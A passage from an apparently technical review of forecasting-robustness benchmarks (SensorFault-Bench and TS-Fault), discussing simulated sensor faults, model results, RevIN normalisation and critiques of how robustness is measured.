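All four datasets are hourly, and every input window covers 96 hours. For two of them, the models forecast a single channel six hours ahead. These channels are fine-particle pollution at Beijing's Tiantan station, forecast from 12 input channels, and the power output of one turbine at the Penmanshiel wind farm, forecast from 65. For the other two, ETTh1 and Traffic, the models forecast every channel 96 hours ahead. Traffic records the share of time that vehicles occupy the road at each of 862 freeway sensors.

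SensorFault-Bench tries up to 40 settings for each model and keeps the one with the lowest error on clean validation data. It does not use faults to choose settings, because people choosing a forecaster usually do not know which sensor will fail or how. It then reports clean MSE, the degradation ratio under the model's worst fault, and the fault-time MSE under that fault.

### One window through one fault

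For example, StuckSensor at severity 0.5 freezes two of ETTh1's seven channels, the number set by the rule for affected channels. The program picks the two at random. Each freezes for 48 readings, which is half of the last 95, rounded up. The program draws each channel's starting point separately, from the 2nd reading to the 49th.

Suppose a sensor freezes at reading 31. Readings 31 to 78 all repeat the value of reading 30, and the sensor works again from reading 79. The model receives the whole window with the frozen readings unmarked and forecasts the next 96 hours for all seven channels. The benchmark compares this forecast with the actual values, and repeats the process for 10,000 test windows with a new severity and new positions each time. For PatchTST, the average MSE rises from 0.431 to 0.566, a ratio of 1.31.

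In this example, the frozen stretch includes the newest reading only if it starts at position 49, which happens in one case out of 48. For MissingData, the gap includes the newest reading in about one window out of 70, averaged over all severities. Nearly all the availability tests therefore involve sensors that have already recovered. An operator whose sensors are down now is probably in a worse position, and SensorFault-Bench barely tests that case.

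### Results for seven forecasters

The models include PatchTST, GRU and DLinear, the convolutional network ModernTCN, and TSMixer, which consists of simple feed-forward layers. The SeasonalNaive baseline uses past readings as its forecasts. Chronos-2 is pretrained on many series and forecasts new ones without further training. The table gives the results for the wind turbine and Traffic.

| | Turbine, clean MSE | Turbine, worst ratio | Turbine, fault-time MSE | Traffic, clean MSE | Traffic, worst ratio | Traffic, fault-time MSE |
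|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SeasonalNaive | 0.389 | 1.320 | 0.514 | 1.270 | 1.210 | 1.537 |
| DLinear | 0.340 | 1.259 | 0.428 | 0.684 | 1.177 | 0.806 |
| GRU | 0.346 | 1.064 | 0.368 | 0.726 | 1.284 | 0.932 |
| ModernTCN | 0.336 | 1.183 | 0.397 | 0.575 | 1.265 | 0.728 |
| TSMixer | 0.353 | 1.256 | 0.443 | 0.631 | 1.290 | 0.814 |
| PatchTST | 0.354 | 1.202 | 0.426 | 0.453 | 1.676 | 0.759 |
| Chronos-2 | 0.401 | 1.160 | 0.466 | 0.602 | 1.911 | 1.150 |

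On the turbine data, ModernTCN and DLinear have lower clean MSE than GRU by only 0.010 and 0.006, and GRU is clearly the best under faults. ModernTCN's worst fault is noise, and GRU's error under noise is at most 0.368, its worst-case error. GRU therefore has a lower overall error than ModernTCN if noise of the benchmark's average strength is present more than about a quarter of the time, and the true threshold may be much lower.

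Traffic shows a similar pattern, but the trade-off favors ModernTCN much less. PatchTST has the lowest clean MSE and the second-largest ratio, while ModernTCN has the lower error under faults. PatchTST's error is 0.122 lower on clean data and only 0.031 higher under MissingData, the worst fault for both models. ModernTCN would have the lower overall error only if such gaps affected more than about 80% of the windows. The benchmark result is correct as stated, but most road authorities should still choose PatchTST on these numbers.

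MissingData is the worst fault on Traffic for every model except Chronos-2, and the fill rule probably contributes a lot. Road traffic rises and falls every day, so repeating one hour's value for up to two days replaces part of that pattern with a flat line, although the latest readings are usually genuine. The same rule worked very well on Gupta's plasma current, which barely changes from one reading to the next.

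On ETTh1, a different model is best on each measure. GRU has the lowest ratio (1.06), PatchTST the lowest clean MSE (0.431) and DLinear the lowest fault-time MSE (0.548). GRU's low ratio is of very little use here because its clean MSE (0.664) is higher than SeasonalNaive's (0.634) and higher than the MSE of DLinear, ModernTCN, TSMixer and PatchTST under their own worst faults. On the Beijing data, GRU has the lowest clean and fault-time MSE, while TSMixer has the lowest ratio (1.15, compared with GRU's 1.25). TSMixer's MSE also rises slightly less under its worst fault (by 0.055, compared with 0.071), but its clean MSE is higher (0.359, compared with 0.281).

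These results support part of what the 2025 benchmark found. GRU again tends to have low ratios. DLinear, which did badly in that benchmark, has the worst ratio on the Beijing data (1.63) but the best on Traffic (1.18).

### Chronos-2

On the two single-target datasets, Chronos-2 did about as well on clean data as copying the last value. Its clean MSE was 0.349 against 0.353 for copying on the Beijing data, and 0.401 against 0.389 on the turbine data. Its ratios on these datasets were the second best, but that matters little when its clean forecasts were so weak. On ETTh1 and Traffic its clean error was respectable, but it had the largest ratios of any model, 1.45 and 1.91.

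A stuck sensor was the worst fault in both cases. On Traffic, StuckSensor raised the model's error by 91%, while the value faults raised it by at most 12% and the timing faults by at most 32%. Windmann and colleagues suggest a plausible explanation, which they did not test, that a model not trained on the task has to judge from context alone whether a flat line comes from a broken sensor or a quiet process.

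Results from one pretrained model are also weak evidence about the whole class. The benchmark fills every gap and gives no model a mask of the missing positions, so the results do not show how much a mask would help a forecaster designed to use one. For a stuck sensor, a mask would help only if separate software had detected the fault.

### Equal clean error, very different sensitivity

Repeated training of a single model provides the most convincing evidence that clean error can miss a weakness. The researchers trained and tuned PatchTST three times on the Beijing data with different random seeds. The clean MSEs were nearly identical, at 0.338, 0.333 and 0.330, but the worst-case ratios were 1.38, 3.46 and 1.35.

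They then looked at the 14 settings from the second run whose clean validation error was within 3% of the best. Four of them combined wide internal vectors (128 numbers) with a high learning rate, and all four were very sensitive to spikes, with an average ratio of 2.39. The other ten averaged 1.33. On clean test data the two groups were practically equal, at 0.340 and 0.336. Settings with only the wide vectors or only the high learning rate did fine, so neither was enough to cause the sensitivity by itself.

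Selection on clean data picked one of the four fragile settings because it happened to have the lowest validation error. The same problem appears in the linear example with two thermometers, where very different weights give the same clean forecasts, but here it arose in an ordinary tuning run. PatchTST therefore has no single robustness value on this dataset, so a plant would have to test the exact trained copy it plans to use.

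### Why the worst fault depends on what is forecast

Value faults, mostly noise, did the most damage on the two single-target datasets, and availability faults did the most damage on ETTh1 and Traffic. Because the two pairs differ in horizon, number of channels and number of targets, the comparison doesn't show which difference matters. The researchers therefore ran ETTh1 in four versions, combining two choices of target (all seven channels or only the oil temperature) with two horizons (96 or 6 hours).

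The class of the worst fault depended more on the forecast target than on the horizon. Switching the target from all channels to oil temperature moved the worst fault from the availability class to the value class for all seven models at 96 hours and for six of them at six hours. The exception was DLinear, whose worst fault at six hours was attenuation for both targets. Changing the horizon moved the worst fault to another class in only one case.

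Windmann and colleagues don't explain the shift, but the difference in clean MSE accounts for much of it. SeasonalNaive copies a single past reading, so noise adds its full variance to the MSE. The expected increase is 0.127 for any target, after averaging that variance over the severities and allowing for the chance that a given channel is affected. With all seven channels, the clean MSE is 0.634, so noise raises it by about 20%, less than the 29% measured for MissingData. With oil temperature alone, the clean MSE is only 0.132, so the same noise nearly doubles it, and the measured increase was 0.129.

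Gaps probably matter less for oil temperature because it changes slowly. The latest readings are therefore almost enough for a good forecast, and the simulated gaps rarely include them.

The same arithmetic gives ratios of 5.6 to 7.5 for oil temperature six hours ahead, far above any in the main results. The ratios are this high because the clean MSEs are about 0.02. The MSEs during faults are only 0.11 to 0.16, which an operator might find quite acceptable.

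### Methods for making a forecaster more robust

SensorFault-Bench also tests seven methods meant to improve robustness. It applies each one to up to five models and compares each model's performance with and without the method.

- Adversarial training searches, at each training step, for the small change to the input that raises the error most, and trains the model on the changed input. The version here finds the change by projected gradient descent (PGD).
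- Randomized training adds random disturbances to the training inputs.
- Fault augmentation adds simulated sensor faults to the training inputs.
- An ensemble combines the forecasts of several trained models.
- Randomized smoothing runs one trained model on several noisy copies of the input and combines the forecasts.
- Adaptive robust loss changes how heavily large errors count during training.
- RevIN, short for reversible instance normalization, rescales each window before the forecast and undoes the rescaling afterwards.

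Fault augmentation would have an unfair advantage if it used the same faults as the test, so SensorFault-Bench uses a separate list for it: steadily growing drifts, gains of up to 2, clipped readings, and short bursts of lost data. The table shows the average change in the worst-case ratio, with negative numbers meaning improvement.

| | Beijing | Turbine | ETTh1 | Traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
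| Adversarial training | −0.136 | −0.059 | 0.000 | +0.023 |
| Randomized training | −0.146 | −0.036 | −0.004 | +0.011 |
| Fault augmentation | −0.039 | −0.019 | −0.001 | −0.025 |
| Ensemble | +0.007 | −0.023 | −0.005 | −0.019 |
| Randomized smoothing | +0.001 | −0.002 | 0.000 | −0.021 |
| Adaptive robust loss | −0.024 | +0.144 | +0.001 | −0.007 |
| RevIN | +0.053 | +0.110 | +0.124 | +0.267 |

Most of these effects are small compared with the differences between models. On the Beijing data, the seven forecasters' ratios range from 1.15 to 1.63, so choosing another model can matter more than adding any of the methods.

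Each training method seems to help mainly against faults that resemble the damage it trains on. Adversarial and randomized training add small errors across the readings, and they help most on the two datasets where noise is the main problem. The faults used in fault augmentation include lost data but nothing like noise, and the method helps most consistently on Traffic, where gaps do the most harm. Four datasets are too few to confirm this pattern, but if it holds, a plant with a record of its own faults could use it to choose a training method.

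Training a linear model with added noise of variance $v$ minimises the clean error plus $v\sum_i w_i^2$, which penalises large weights that cancel each other out. Such training should therefore help DLinear. On the Beijing data, randomized training cut DLinear's ratio from 1.63 to 1.31 and raised its clean MSE by only 0.003. Adversarial training achieved the same reduction without raising the clean error.

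Some models differ from these averages. Randomized training also improved TSMixer's ratio on the Beijing data by 0.038, but the model forecast worse both with and without faults. Its clean MSE rose from 0.359 to 0.464, and its fault-time MSE rose by about as much. On Traffic, fault augmentation had a modest average effect but a large one for PatchTST, whose fault-time MSE fell from 0.759 to 0.681 with almost no change in clean error. This is lower than ModernTCN's 0.728, which removes the one reason to prefer ModernTCN. PatchTST improved with all three training seeds, although the size of the gain varied.

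Ensembles improved the ratio less but lowered both clean and fault-time error on all four datasets in the main run. They look like the safest choice of the seven for someone who doesn't know which faults to expect, though they require running several models.

### Why RevIN lowers clean error and raises degradation

RevIN is a standard component of recent forecasting models, so its results deserve a closer look. In the form given in *EMForecaster* (2025), it subtracts the window's own mean $\mu$ from each reading and divides by the window's own standard deviation $\sigma$. The model $f$ makes its forecast from these normalised readings, and a final step restores the mean and the scale. Leaving out two learned parameters, the forecast is

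$$\hat{y} = \mu + \sigma\, f\!\left(\frac{x-\mu}{\sigma}\right)$$

This helps when the level of a series changes between training and use. If electricity demand is higher this year than during training, the model still gets readings centred on zero, and the last step puts the forecast at this year's level.

RevIN also hides an offset fault from the model. Adding a constant $c$ to every reading in a channel raises $\mu$ by $c$ but leaves $\sigma$ and the normalised readings unchanged, so the model cannot correct the fault and the channel's forecast shifts by exactly $c$. At full severity $c$ is 0.75, which adds about 0.56 to the channel's MSE. A model without RevIN could discount readings that are unusually high or inconsistent with the other channels.

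A stuck sensor can have a similar effect. Suppose a reading swings daily between −1 and 1 and the sensor sticks at the peak for half of the window, raising the window's mean from 0 to 0.5. Even if the model ignores the flat part and forecasts a normal daily swing around zero, the last step lifts the whole forecast by 0.5.

The measurements fit this account. RevIN increased the average ratio under both Drift and StuckSensor on all four datasets. On Traffic, it lowered clean MSE by 0.063 but raised the worst fault-time MSE by 0.071, and on ETTh1 the changes were −0.045 and +0.010. The ratio rises partly because the clean error in its denominator is smaller, but that can't explain the higher error under faults. Windmann and colleagues propose the same mechanism but note that their comparisons don't isolate it.

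RevIN can still be useful when it raises the ratio of fault-time to clean MSE. On ETTh1, it cut GRU's clean MSE from 0.664 to 0.523 and its fault-time MSE from 0.707 to 0.667. The ratio rose because clean MSE fell by a larger proportion.

PatchTST already contains this kind of normalisation, so the researchers did not test RevIN on it. The normalisation may explain much of PatchTST's fragility on Traffic. Adding RevIN raises the ratios of ModernTCN and TSMixer to 1.60 and 1.64, close to PatchTST's 1.68. Testing PatchTST without its normalisation would show how much it contributes.

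Other researchers have doubts about RevIN even on clean data. Berthelier, Nabil and colleagues (2026), in *On the Role of Reversible Instance Normalization*, removed its components one at a time and found several redundant or even harmful. *Noise or Signal?* (2025) reports that RevIN increased DLinear's MSE by 683% on an electricity dataset. In SensorFault-Bench, adding RevIN never changed DLinear's clean MSE by more than 0.010, so the 683% increase is probably specific to that paper's dataset or set-up.

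### Which results survive other choices

Windmann and colleagues checked their design more thoroughly than is usual in this field. Each of the 12 comparisons (three measures on four datasets) had the same winning model with all three training seeds, although the ratios varied, most of all for PatchTST on the Beijing data. RevIN raised both the average ratio and the average fault-time error on every dataset with every seed. Reversing the direction of the offsets and spikes did not change any of the winners.

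Milder faults changed more of the results. When the researchers drew severities averaging one third instead of one half, the model with the lowest ratio stayed the same on every dataset, but the model with the lowest fault-time error changed on two. PatchTST overtook ModernTCN on Traffic by 0.042, and ModernTCN overtook GRU on the turbine data by a negligible 0.001. RevIN also stopped harming fault-time error on Traffic, where its effect went from +0.071 to −0.002. Whether RevIN is worth using on Traffic therefore depends on how severe the faults are, and the benchmark has no data on that.

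Choosing the methods' settings on faulty validation data instead of clean data changed the selected version in 18 of 28 searches, but largely the same methods helped. The largest change was for adaptive robust loss on the turbine data, where the average increase in the ratio shrank from 0.144 to 0.069. Fault augmentation's average improvement on the Beijing data grew from 0.039 to 0.090.

Averaging over the eight faults instead of taking the worst one did not change which model had the lowest ratio on three datasets, but it makes more difference to Chronos-2's results. On Traffic, Chronos-2's average ratio is 1.293, slightly better than PatchTST's 1.296, and on ETTh1 it is 1.170 against PatchTST's 1.163. Chronos-2 is therefore not much more fragile than PatchTST in general, but it handles stuck sensors very badly, which only the worst-case score shows.

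The remaining limits come mostly from simulation. Each test contains only one fault at a time, so the results don't cover sensors that fail in several ways at once. Fault strengths are set in standard deviations, and 0.75 standard deviations may be a gross error for one instrument and routine for another. None of the faults comes from a recorded failure in the plants concerned, and the researchers excluded long outages when they prepared the Beijing and turbine data. They also filled shorter gaps with the last reading, so even the "clean" Beijing record contains some flat stretches of up to a day, and about 1.3% of the Beijing values used as the true future are filled in. The researchers treat the benchmark as a first screening, to be followed by tests against the faults that a particular plant has recorded.

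## Faults that rewrite the recent history: TS-Fault

In SensorFault-Bench, stuck sensors and gaps have nearly always ended by the time the forecast begins. The benchmark *TS-Fault* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, June 2026) also tests faults that start partway through the input window and last until its final reading, so that the newest readings are wrong. In about 70% of the tests with these lasting faults, the model's error rose at least tenfold. The size of these errors depends on the benchmark's design, in which the pattern from before the fault always returns at the moment the forecast begins. Zhao and colleagues conclude that the most accurate models on clean data tend to be the most fragile, but that conclusion depends on how they measured robustness.

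### How TS-Fault builds and places a fault

The input window is a table $X$ with a row for each time step and a column for each channel. A fault operator $\mathcal{T}_\Theta$ turns it into a damaged table of the same size. $\Theta$ contains settings an engineer would recognise, such as when the fault starts, which channels it affects and how strong it is. The true future values stay unchanged.

A fault in an uneventful stretch of history may hardly change the forecast. The program therefore scores each candidate stretch $W$ and picks one at random from those with the highest scores:

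$$S(W) = \lambda_1 S_{\text{cp}} + \lambda_2 S_{\text{per}} + \lambda_3 S_{\text{var}} + \lambda_4 S_{\text{pred}}$$

- $S_{\text{cp}}$ is high where the series changes its behaviour. The program fits a simple predictor to each half of the stretch and measures how badly it predicts the other half.
- $S_{\text{per}}$ is high near a peak or trough of the main cycle.
- $S_{\text{var}}$ is high where the readings fluctuate strongly.
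- $S_{\text{pred}}$ is high where a reference forecaster depends on the stretch. The program hides the stretch and records how far the forecast moves.

The weights $\lambda$ differ between the kinds of fault. A stretch that is important for the reference forecaster may not be important for another model, and Zhao and colleagues report no comparison with randomly placed faults, so it is unclear how much the scoring adds.

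### Four kinds of fault

In a time-warped shock, a sensor briefly spikes or saturates and a data buffer then records the event at the wrong time. The program adds an event of shape $a_t$ and size $\alpha$ to the readings, then replays the stretch along a distorted clock $\phi(t)$, which can shift, stretch or bend it:

$$\tilde{x}_t = x_t + \alpha\, a_t, \qquad x'_t = \tilde{x}_{\phi(t)}$$

A dependency fracture breaks the usual relations between channels. The program selects a group of strongly correlated channels and makes one of them the root. For every other channel $j$ in the group, it estimates the usual delay $\hat{\tau}_j$ and strength $\hat{g}_j$ of the response to the root. It then adds a common event $u$ to the group with the wrong delays and strengths:

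$$x'^{(j)}_t = x^{(j)}_t + (\hat{g}_j + \Delta g_j)\, u_{t-\hat{\tau}_j-\Delta\tau_j}$$

Two thermometers that normally rise together might now move in opposite directions, although each looks plausible by itself. The event is added to the original readings, which keep their normal correlations, so only the event breaks the pattern.

The regime change imitates a system that starts behaving differently while its monitoring loses data, such as a power grid entering emergency operation. The program splits the series into trend, seasonal pattern and remainder, and alters all three after a switch time $\tau$. The trend $T_t$ becomes

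$$\tilde{T}_t = T_t + \Delta_\beta\,(t-\tau) + \Delta_b$$

The level jumps by $\Delta_b$ and then moves further from the original series at every step. If the temperature trend at the example weather station increased by 0.5 °C per hour 48 hours before the forecast, the latest reading would be 24 °C too high. A smooth weight blends the old series into the new one, so the switch is gradual. The program also deletes blocks of readings, most often around the switch, and replaces them with fill values.

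In a cascade, a faulty sensor affects other parts of the system. The program looks for root channels whose past does most to improve predictions of other channels. It then biases, saturates, coarsens or freezes the root readings. The resulting error $e^{(r)}$ in each root $r$ moves a downstream channel $j$ by

$$\zeta^{(j)}_t = \sum_r \gamma_{rj} \sum_{\ell} k_{rj}(\ell)\; e^{(r)}_{t-\Delta_{rj}-\ell}$$

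Here $\gamma_{rj}$ sets the strength of the effect, $\Delta_{rj}$ delays it, and $k_{rj}$ makes it fade over later steps. The further a downstream channel moves, the more of its readings the program deletes.

Zhao and colleagues class shocks and fractures as observation-level faults because they corrupt only the recorded values. They class regime changes and cascades as mechanism-level faults because these also change the process that produces the values.

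### Results for 21 models

The tests use six datasets: the four electricity transformer records, Electricity (321 channels of power consumption) and Weather (21 channels). Each model takes 336 steps as input and forecasts the next 96. The six datasets, four kinds of fault and five severities make 120 configurations. Each configuration has 20 windows, and every model forecasts each window in both clean and damaged form. Of the 21 models, 18 are fitted to the data and three (TimesFM, Chronos and Moirai) are pretrained.

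| Fault | Median rise in error | Correlation between clean and fault-time rankings | Error at least ten times clean error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time-warped shock | 3.7% | 0.925 | none |
| Dependency fracture | 0.1% | 0.952 | none |
| Regime change | about 18,000% | 0.032 | 537 of 625 tests |
| Cascade | about 1,400% | 0.055 | 347 of 625 tests |

Each test is one model in one configuration. The correlations are Spearman rank correlations, which are 1 when two rankings are identical, −1 when one reverses the other, and near 0 when they are unrelated. All 884 tenfold increases came from regime changes and cascades.

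The next table shows ten of the models, averaged over all four kinds of fault. Rank 1 is best.

| Model | Clean MSE | Fault-time MSE | Average ratio | Clean rank | Robustness rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| N-BEATS | 0.449 | 21.6 | 55 | 1 | 7 |
| TimesFM | 0.516 | 162.7 | 555 | 2 | 18 |
| iTransformer | 0.529 | 83.2 | 272 | 3 | 21 |
| PatchTST | 0.551 | 86.6 | 263 | 6 | 14 |
| Chronos | 0.613 | 165.6 | 513 | 11 | 17 |
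| GRU | 0.680 | 0.775 | 1.14 | 12 | 3 |
| Moirai | 0.682 | 153.1 | 366 | 13 | 10 |
| LSTM | 0.733 | 0.780 | 1.07 | 14 | 2 |
| TCN | 0.874 | 7.4 | 7.9 | 16 | 1 |
| Last value | 1.238 | 129.5 | 106 | 21 | 4 |

Some statements in the paper do not match its own figures. Zhao and colleagues write that the leaders on clean data, including N-BEATS, fall to the bottom of the robustness ranking, but N-BEATS ranks 7th of 21. They also write that the three pretrained models are the most accurate on clean data. By clean MSE, only TimesFM is near the top, while Chronos and Moirai are in the middle. By MAE, TimesFM is first and Chronos fifth, so the claim fits Chronos somewhat better, but it still does not fit Moirai.

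### What the negative correlation measures

The main result is a correlation of −0.544 between clean accuracy and robustness, or −0.509 without the pretrained models. Zhao and colleagues infer that choosing a forecaster by its clean error can be worse than choosing at random. Their robustness ranking uses the median relative degradation, which is the degradation ratio minus 1, as a percentage. The averages they publish for all 21 models are enough to repeat the calculation with other measures:

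| Measure of robustness | Correlation with clean accuracy |
|---|---|
| Median relative degradation | −0.54 |
| Average degradation ratio | −0.48 |
| Average degradation difference | +0.04 |
| Average fault-time error | +0.05 |

Only the measures that divide by clean error give a negative correlation, because a small denominator makes accurate models look fragile. The other two show almost no relation. This is still a serious problem for anyone choosing a model from a clean leaderboard, but it doesn't mean that the top-ranked model is the worst choice. Zhao and colleagues note that a ranking by average fault-time error also doesn't match the clean ranking, which supports their weaker claim that clean accuracy does not predict robustness.

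The median adds another distortion because half of the configurations contain shocks or fractures, which do little damage, while the other half contain faults that do enormous damage. The overall median falls near the boundary between the two groups and represents neither. This may explain why the last-value forecaster ranks 4th in robustness and N-BEATS only 7th, although N-BEATS has a much lower clean error and about a sixth of the fault-time error. TCN ranks first even though its fault-time error is more than nine times the LSTM's.

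The correlations for the separate kinds of fault appear to rank fault-time error instead. Shocks raise the error by only a few percent, so the fault-time ranking would be expected to resemble the clean one, as it does with a correlation of 0.925. Ranking the models by their relative degradation under shocks gives a correlation of about −0.65. The ranking therefore holds under shocks but reverses overall partly because the two correlations use different measures. The near-zero correlations under regime changes and cascades don't have this problem, so they are better evidence than the −0.544.

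Zhao and colleagues address the objection that small denominators make the pretrained models look fragile. They reply that these models also have the three largest absolute increases in MSE, between 152 and 165. This answers the objection for those three models, but the overall correlation disappears when absolute increases replace relative ones.

TimesFM's average ratio of 555 across six datasets comes mostly from Electricity, where the ratio is 2,090. Without Electricity, the average is 248. The Electricity ratio is high because TimesFM's clean MSE there is low, about 0.10 compared with 0.70 on ETTh1. Its fault-time MSE is slightly lower on Electricity than on ETTh1 (214 compared with 234). Clean error explains the differences between datasets better than the number of channels, which is how Zhao and colleagues explain the high ratios on Electricity, with its 321 channels. The last-value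 forecaster has a lower ratio on Electricity than on ETTh1, and most models have lower ratios on Weather, which has 21 channels, than on the seven-channel transformer data.

### How far the faults move the readings

The last-value forecaster gives a rough measure of the damage because its forecast moves by exactly as much as the final reading. Zhao and colleagues do not state whether the data are standardised, but the clean errors suggest that they are. PatchTST's clean MSE on ETTh1 works out at 0.54, close to the values measured on standardised data by Huang and colleagues (0.41) and Windmann and colleagues (0.43).

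If so, the average fault-time MSE of 129.5 means that the last reading is typically off by about 11 standard deviations. Since shocks and fractures have almost no effect on this forecaster, the other faults must be even larger. In the median regime-change configuration, its error rises by about 27,400%, which implies a shift of roughly 18 standard deviations, or 90 °C at the example weather station. For cascades, the implied shift is about 5 standard deviations, averaged over affected and unaffected channels.

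A simple range check would reject such a temperature, turning the silent fault into a declared one that the forecaster or its fill rule could handle as a gap. The mildest severity is harder to catch, because the last readings under regime changes and cascades are off by somewhat less than 5 standard deviations on average. Many of the differences between models are already visible at that severity, where the average MSE is 12.3 for TimesFM, 7.9 for PatchTST, 2.5 for N-BEATS and 0.77 for the LSTM. These figures are probably more relevant to a monitored system than averages that include the strongest faults.

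TS-Fault also lacks a baseline that ignores the input. A forecaster that always predicts the training average would have a ratio of 1 and, on standardised data, an MSE of about 1 with or without faults. Only GRU and LSTM would have a lower error than this baseline under faults. The LSTM's clean MSE is close to the baseline's on some datasets (about 0.9 on ETTh1), so part of its robustness may come from making little use of the input.

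The size and timing of the faults also complicate the distinction between observation-level and mechanism-level faults. Shocks and fractures affect a limited stretch of the input and seldom reach the final reading, as shown by the last-value forecaster's median degradation of zero under both. Ledolter, in *The effect of additive outliers on the forecasts from ARIMA models*, found that a single extreme value barely changes an ARIMA model's point forecasts unless it occurs close to the start of the forecast. Regime changes and cascades continue to the end of the input. An observation-level fault that lasted until the forecast, such as a constant offset of 18 standard deviations, would probably do similar damage. TS-Fault includes no such fault, so the results do not show whether the mechanism matters or only the size and position of the error.

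### Whether a forecast should follow the change

Keeping the true future fixed makes sense when a sensor is broken, but less so when the system itself has changed. If a power grid enters emergency operation, demand in the next hours will probably follow the new pattern. In TS-Fault, the new pattern fills the latest part of the history, but the future follows the old one, so a model that correctly detects and follows the change gets a large error. The cascade has the same problem whenever the fault is supposed to have changed the real state of a downstream channel.

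*Severe but Harmless* (Bishi, Okonkwo and Okunoye, 2026) shows how much this choice matters. It proves that if a forecaster $f$ normalises each window as RevIN does, replacing every reading $x$ with $ax+b$, where $a$ is positive, changes the forecast in the same way: $f(ax+b) = a f(x) + b$. Suppose only the level changes, by $b$. If the future also moves by $b$, the forecast error does not change. If the future stays where it was, the forecast is off by an additional $b$ and the MSE rises by about $b^2$, which is more than 300 when $b = 18$.

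Bishi and colleagues confirmed this property in released copies of Chronos-2 and TimesFM 2.5. Doubling a real input window doubled Chronos-2's forecasts exactly. TS-Fault cites the 2024 papers on Chronos and TimesFM, so it may have used earlier versions. According to *NoRIN* (2026), RevIN is part of iTransformer as well as PatchTST.

Bishi and colleagues compared nine changes of condition in real traffic data, such as from weekdays to weekends or from rush hour to quieter times. In seven of them, the two pretrained models did as well as before or better, and the largest rise in MAE was 29%. In TS-Fault's regime changes, TimesFM's MSE rose by a median of 87,000%. The traffic changes were far milder, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the target, but it shows that a pretrained model's error need not rise sharply when the regime changes.

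*SynForecast* (2026) provides a more controlled comparison, using artificial monthly series. In it, a level shift of three standard deviations continues into the forecast period. A forecaster that copies the value from one season earlier is then unaffected unless the shift falls within the last season. In TS-Fault, the same kind of forecaster has a fault-time MSE of 118.5.

Other researchers want forecasters to follow a change. *In-Context Learning Under Regime Change* (Dudley, Bi and colleagues, 2026) studies how a Transformer can detect a change and then discard or downweight older evidence. *Position* (Dai, Cai and colleagues, 2026) argues that a general forecaster cannot dismiss a sudden break as an error, because it may be real. A flat line at zero can mean a disconnected battery sensor or a shop that has closed for the night. The paper proposes measuring time to recovery, which is how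 long a model takes to adapt after an outside intervention. TS-Fault rewards a forecaster for ignoring the new regime, but such a forecaster would do badly on that measure.

This dispute has no general answer, because identical histories can have different futures. The right target depends on information that isn't in the series, such as a maintenance log or a notice that the grid has entered emergency operation. TS-Fault's regime changes are a fair test for an operator who knows that such patterns are always false. For anyone else, a test would have to include both real and false changes.

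Ekstrand, Taghiyarrenani and Nowaczyk (2025), in *Contrastive Time-Series Forecasting with Anomalies*, tested forecasts of ATM cash demand with two kinds of anomaly. Some affected only the history, while others continued into the future and changed the target too. Of six models, iTransformer had the lowest MSE when the anomaly ended (0.183) but the second highest when it continued (0.350). Informer was fourth in the first case and best in the second (0.248). The model most robust to false changes may therefore not be the one that responds best to real ones.

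Ekstrand and colleagues then trained the models on both kinds of anomaly, with a penalty if the internal representation changed much more or much less than the true future did. For iTransformer, this cut the error under continuing anomalies from 0.350 to 0.276 and barely changed it under the other two conditions. But anomalies that ended always began in the first half of the window, while continuing ones always began near its end. A model could learn to tell them apart by timing alone, which would not help with a sensor that fails shortly before the forecast.

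*Beyond Static Leaderboards* (2026) proposes a score that could avoid a fixed target. It changes one feature of a series, such as its trend, and compares the change in the forecast with the change in the true future. A model scores well when the two match. Adding false changes, which should not alter the forecast, would test on one scale whether a model follows real changes and ignores false ones.

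The same conflict limits a common repair for normalisation. *Noise or Signal?* replaced the mean and standard deviation in RevIN with the median and a median-based measure of spread. On the electricity data where RevIN had raised DLinear's MSE by 683%, this made the error slightly lower than with no normalisation. The median would also resist a TS-Fault regime change that covered less than half of the window. But as the paper points out, a normaliser that resists sudden changes also reacts too little when the change is real.

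### Why recurrent models stay stable

The errors of LSTM and GRU barely change under faults that multiply other models' errors by hundreds. Zhao and colleagues attribute this to smoothing by the hidden state, which carries information from step to step and dilutes faults. Another possible reason is that the hidden state's values cannot exceed a fixed limit, however extreme the readings are.

Bonassi, Farina and Scattolini (2020), in *On the stability properties of Gated Recurrent Units neural networks*, prove such a limit for the GRU. At each step, the network updates its state $h$ by

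$$h_{t+1} = z \circ h_t + (1-z) \circ \tanh(\cdots)$$

Every entry of $z$ lies between 0 and 1, and the hyperbolic tangent lies between −1 and 1. Each new entry of the state is therefore a weighted average of the old entry and a number between −1 and 1, so a state that starts within these limits stays within them. If the forecast is a weighted sum of the state's entries, it is bounded too. For example, if the absolute values of the output weights add up to 4 and there is no constant term, the forecast stays between −4 and 4 whether the sensor reports 5 or 5,000. *LSTM Neural Networks* (2019) gives the same limits for the vector that feeds an LSTM's output.

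If smoothing diluted a fault by a fixed proportion, a larger fault would still do proportionally more damage, whereas with a limited state the damage should level off. From the mildest to the strongest severity, the MSE that faults add grows about 26-fold for the last-value forecaster and 23-fold for TCN, but only about 1.5-fold for LSTM and GRU. TCN's standard form does not limit its internal values. This pattern fits the limited-state explanation better, but that explanation remains a hypothesis because no experiment in TS-Fault changes the limit alone.

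Adding RevIN to an LSTM would be an informative test. The network's internal limits would remain, but RevIN's last step would add the faulty window's level back to the forecast, so the protection should largely disappear. SensorFault-Bench contains a mild version of this test, in which RevIN raised GRU's worst ratio on ETTh1 from 1.06 to about 1.28.

Networks without such a limit might also give moderate outputs on extreme inputs. *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* (Kang, Setlur and colleagues, 2023) found that the outputs of image and text networks often drift towards a constant as inputs become less familiar. This constant is close to the best prediction the network could make without any input. Unfamiliar inputs produce weaker internal signals, so the network's fixed terms largely determine the output. The trained Transformers in TS-Fault do not behave this way on average,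 since a forecast near the training average would have an MSE of about 1 and their MSEs are between 24 and 88. RevIN's last step may be one reason.

A forecast that stays within limits may still be of little use. Gupta's LSTM did worse than a forecast of the average when zeros replaced the last fifth of its input. *Exactness at Inference* (2026) adds that a plausible constant may be more dangerous than a diverging prediction because it arouses less suspicion. An operator would easily notice TimesFM's typical error under TS-Fault, which is about 13 standard deviations. An LSTM under the same faults is far more accurate, but its forecast may look normal even when it contains little information about the current state.

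### Realism and tuning to the test

Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that they constructed their faults rather than taking them from incident records. They argue that each kind follows documented failures, including the Texas blackout of 2021, and that structural resemblance matters more than historical origin. The documented cases show that gaps cluster around crises and that faults spread, but not that readings move by 18 standard deviations or that the old pattern returns just as the forecast begins.

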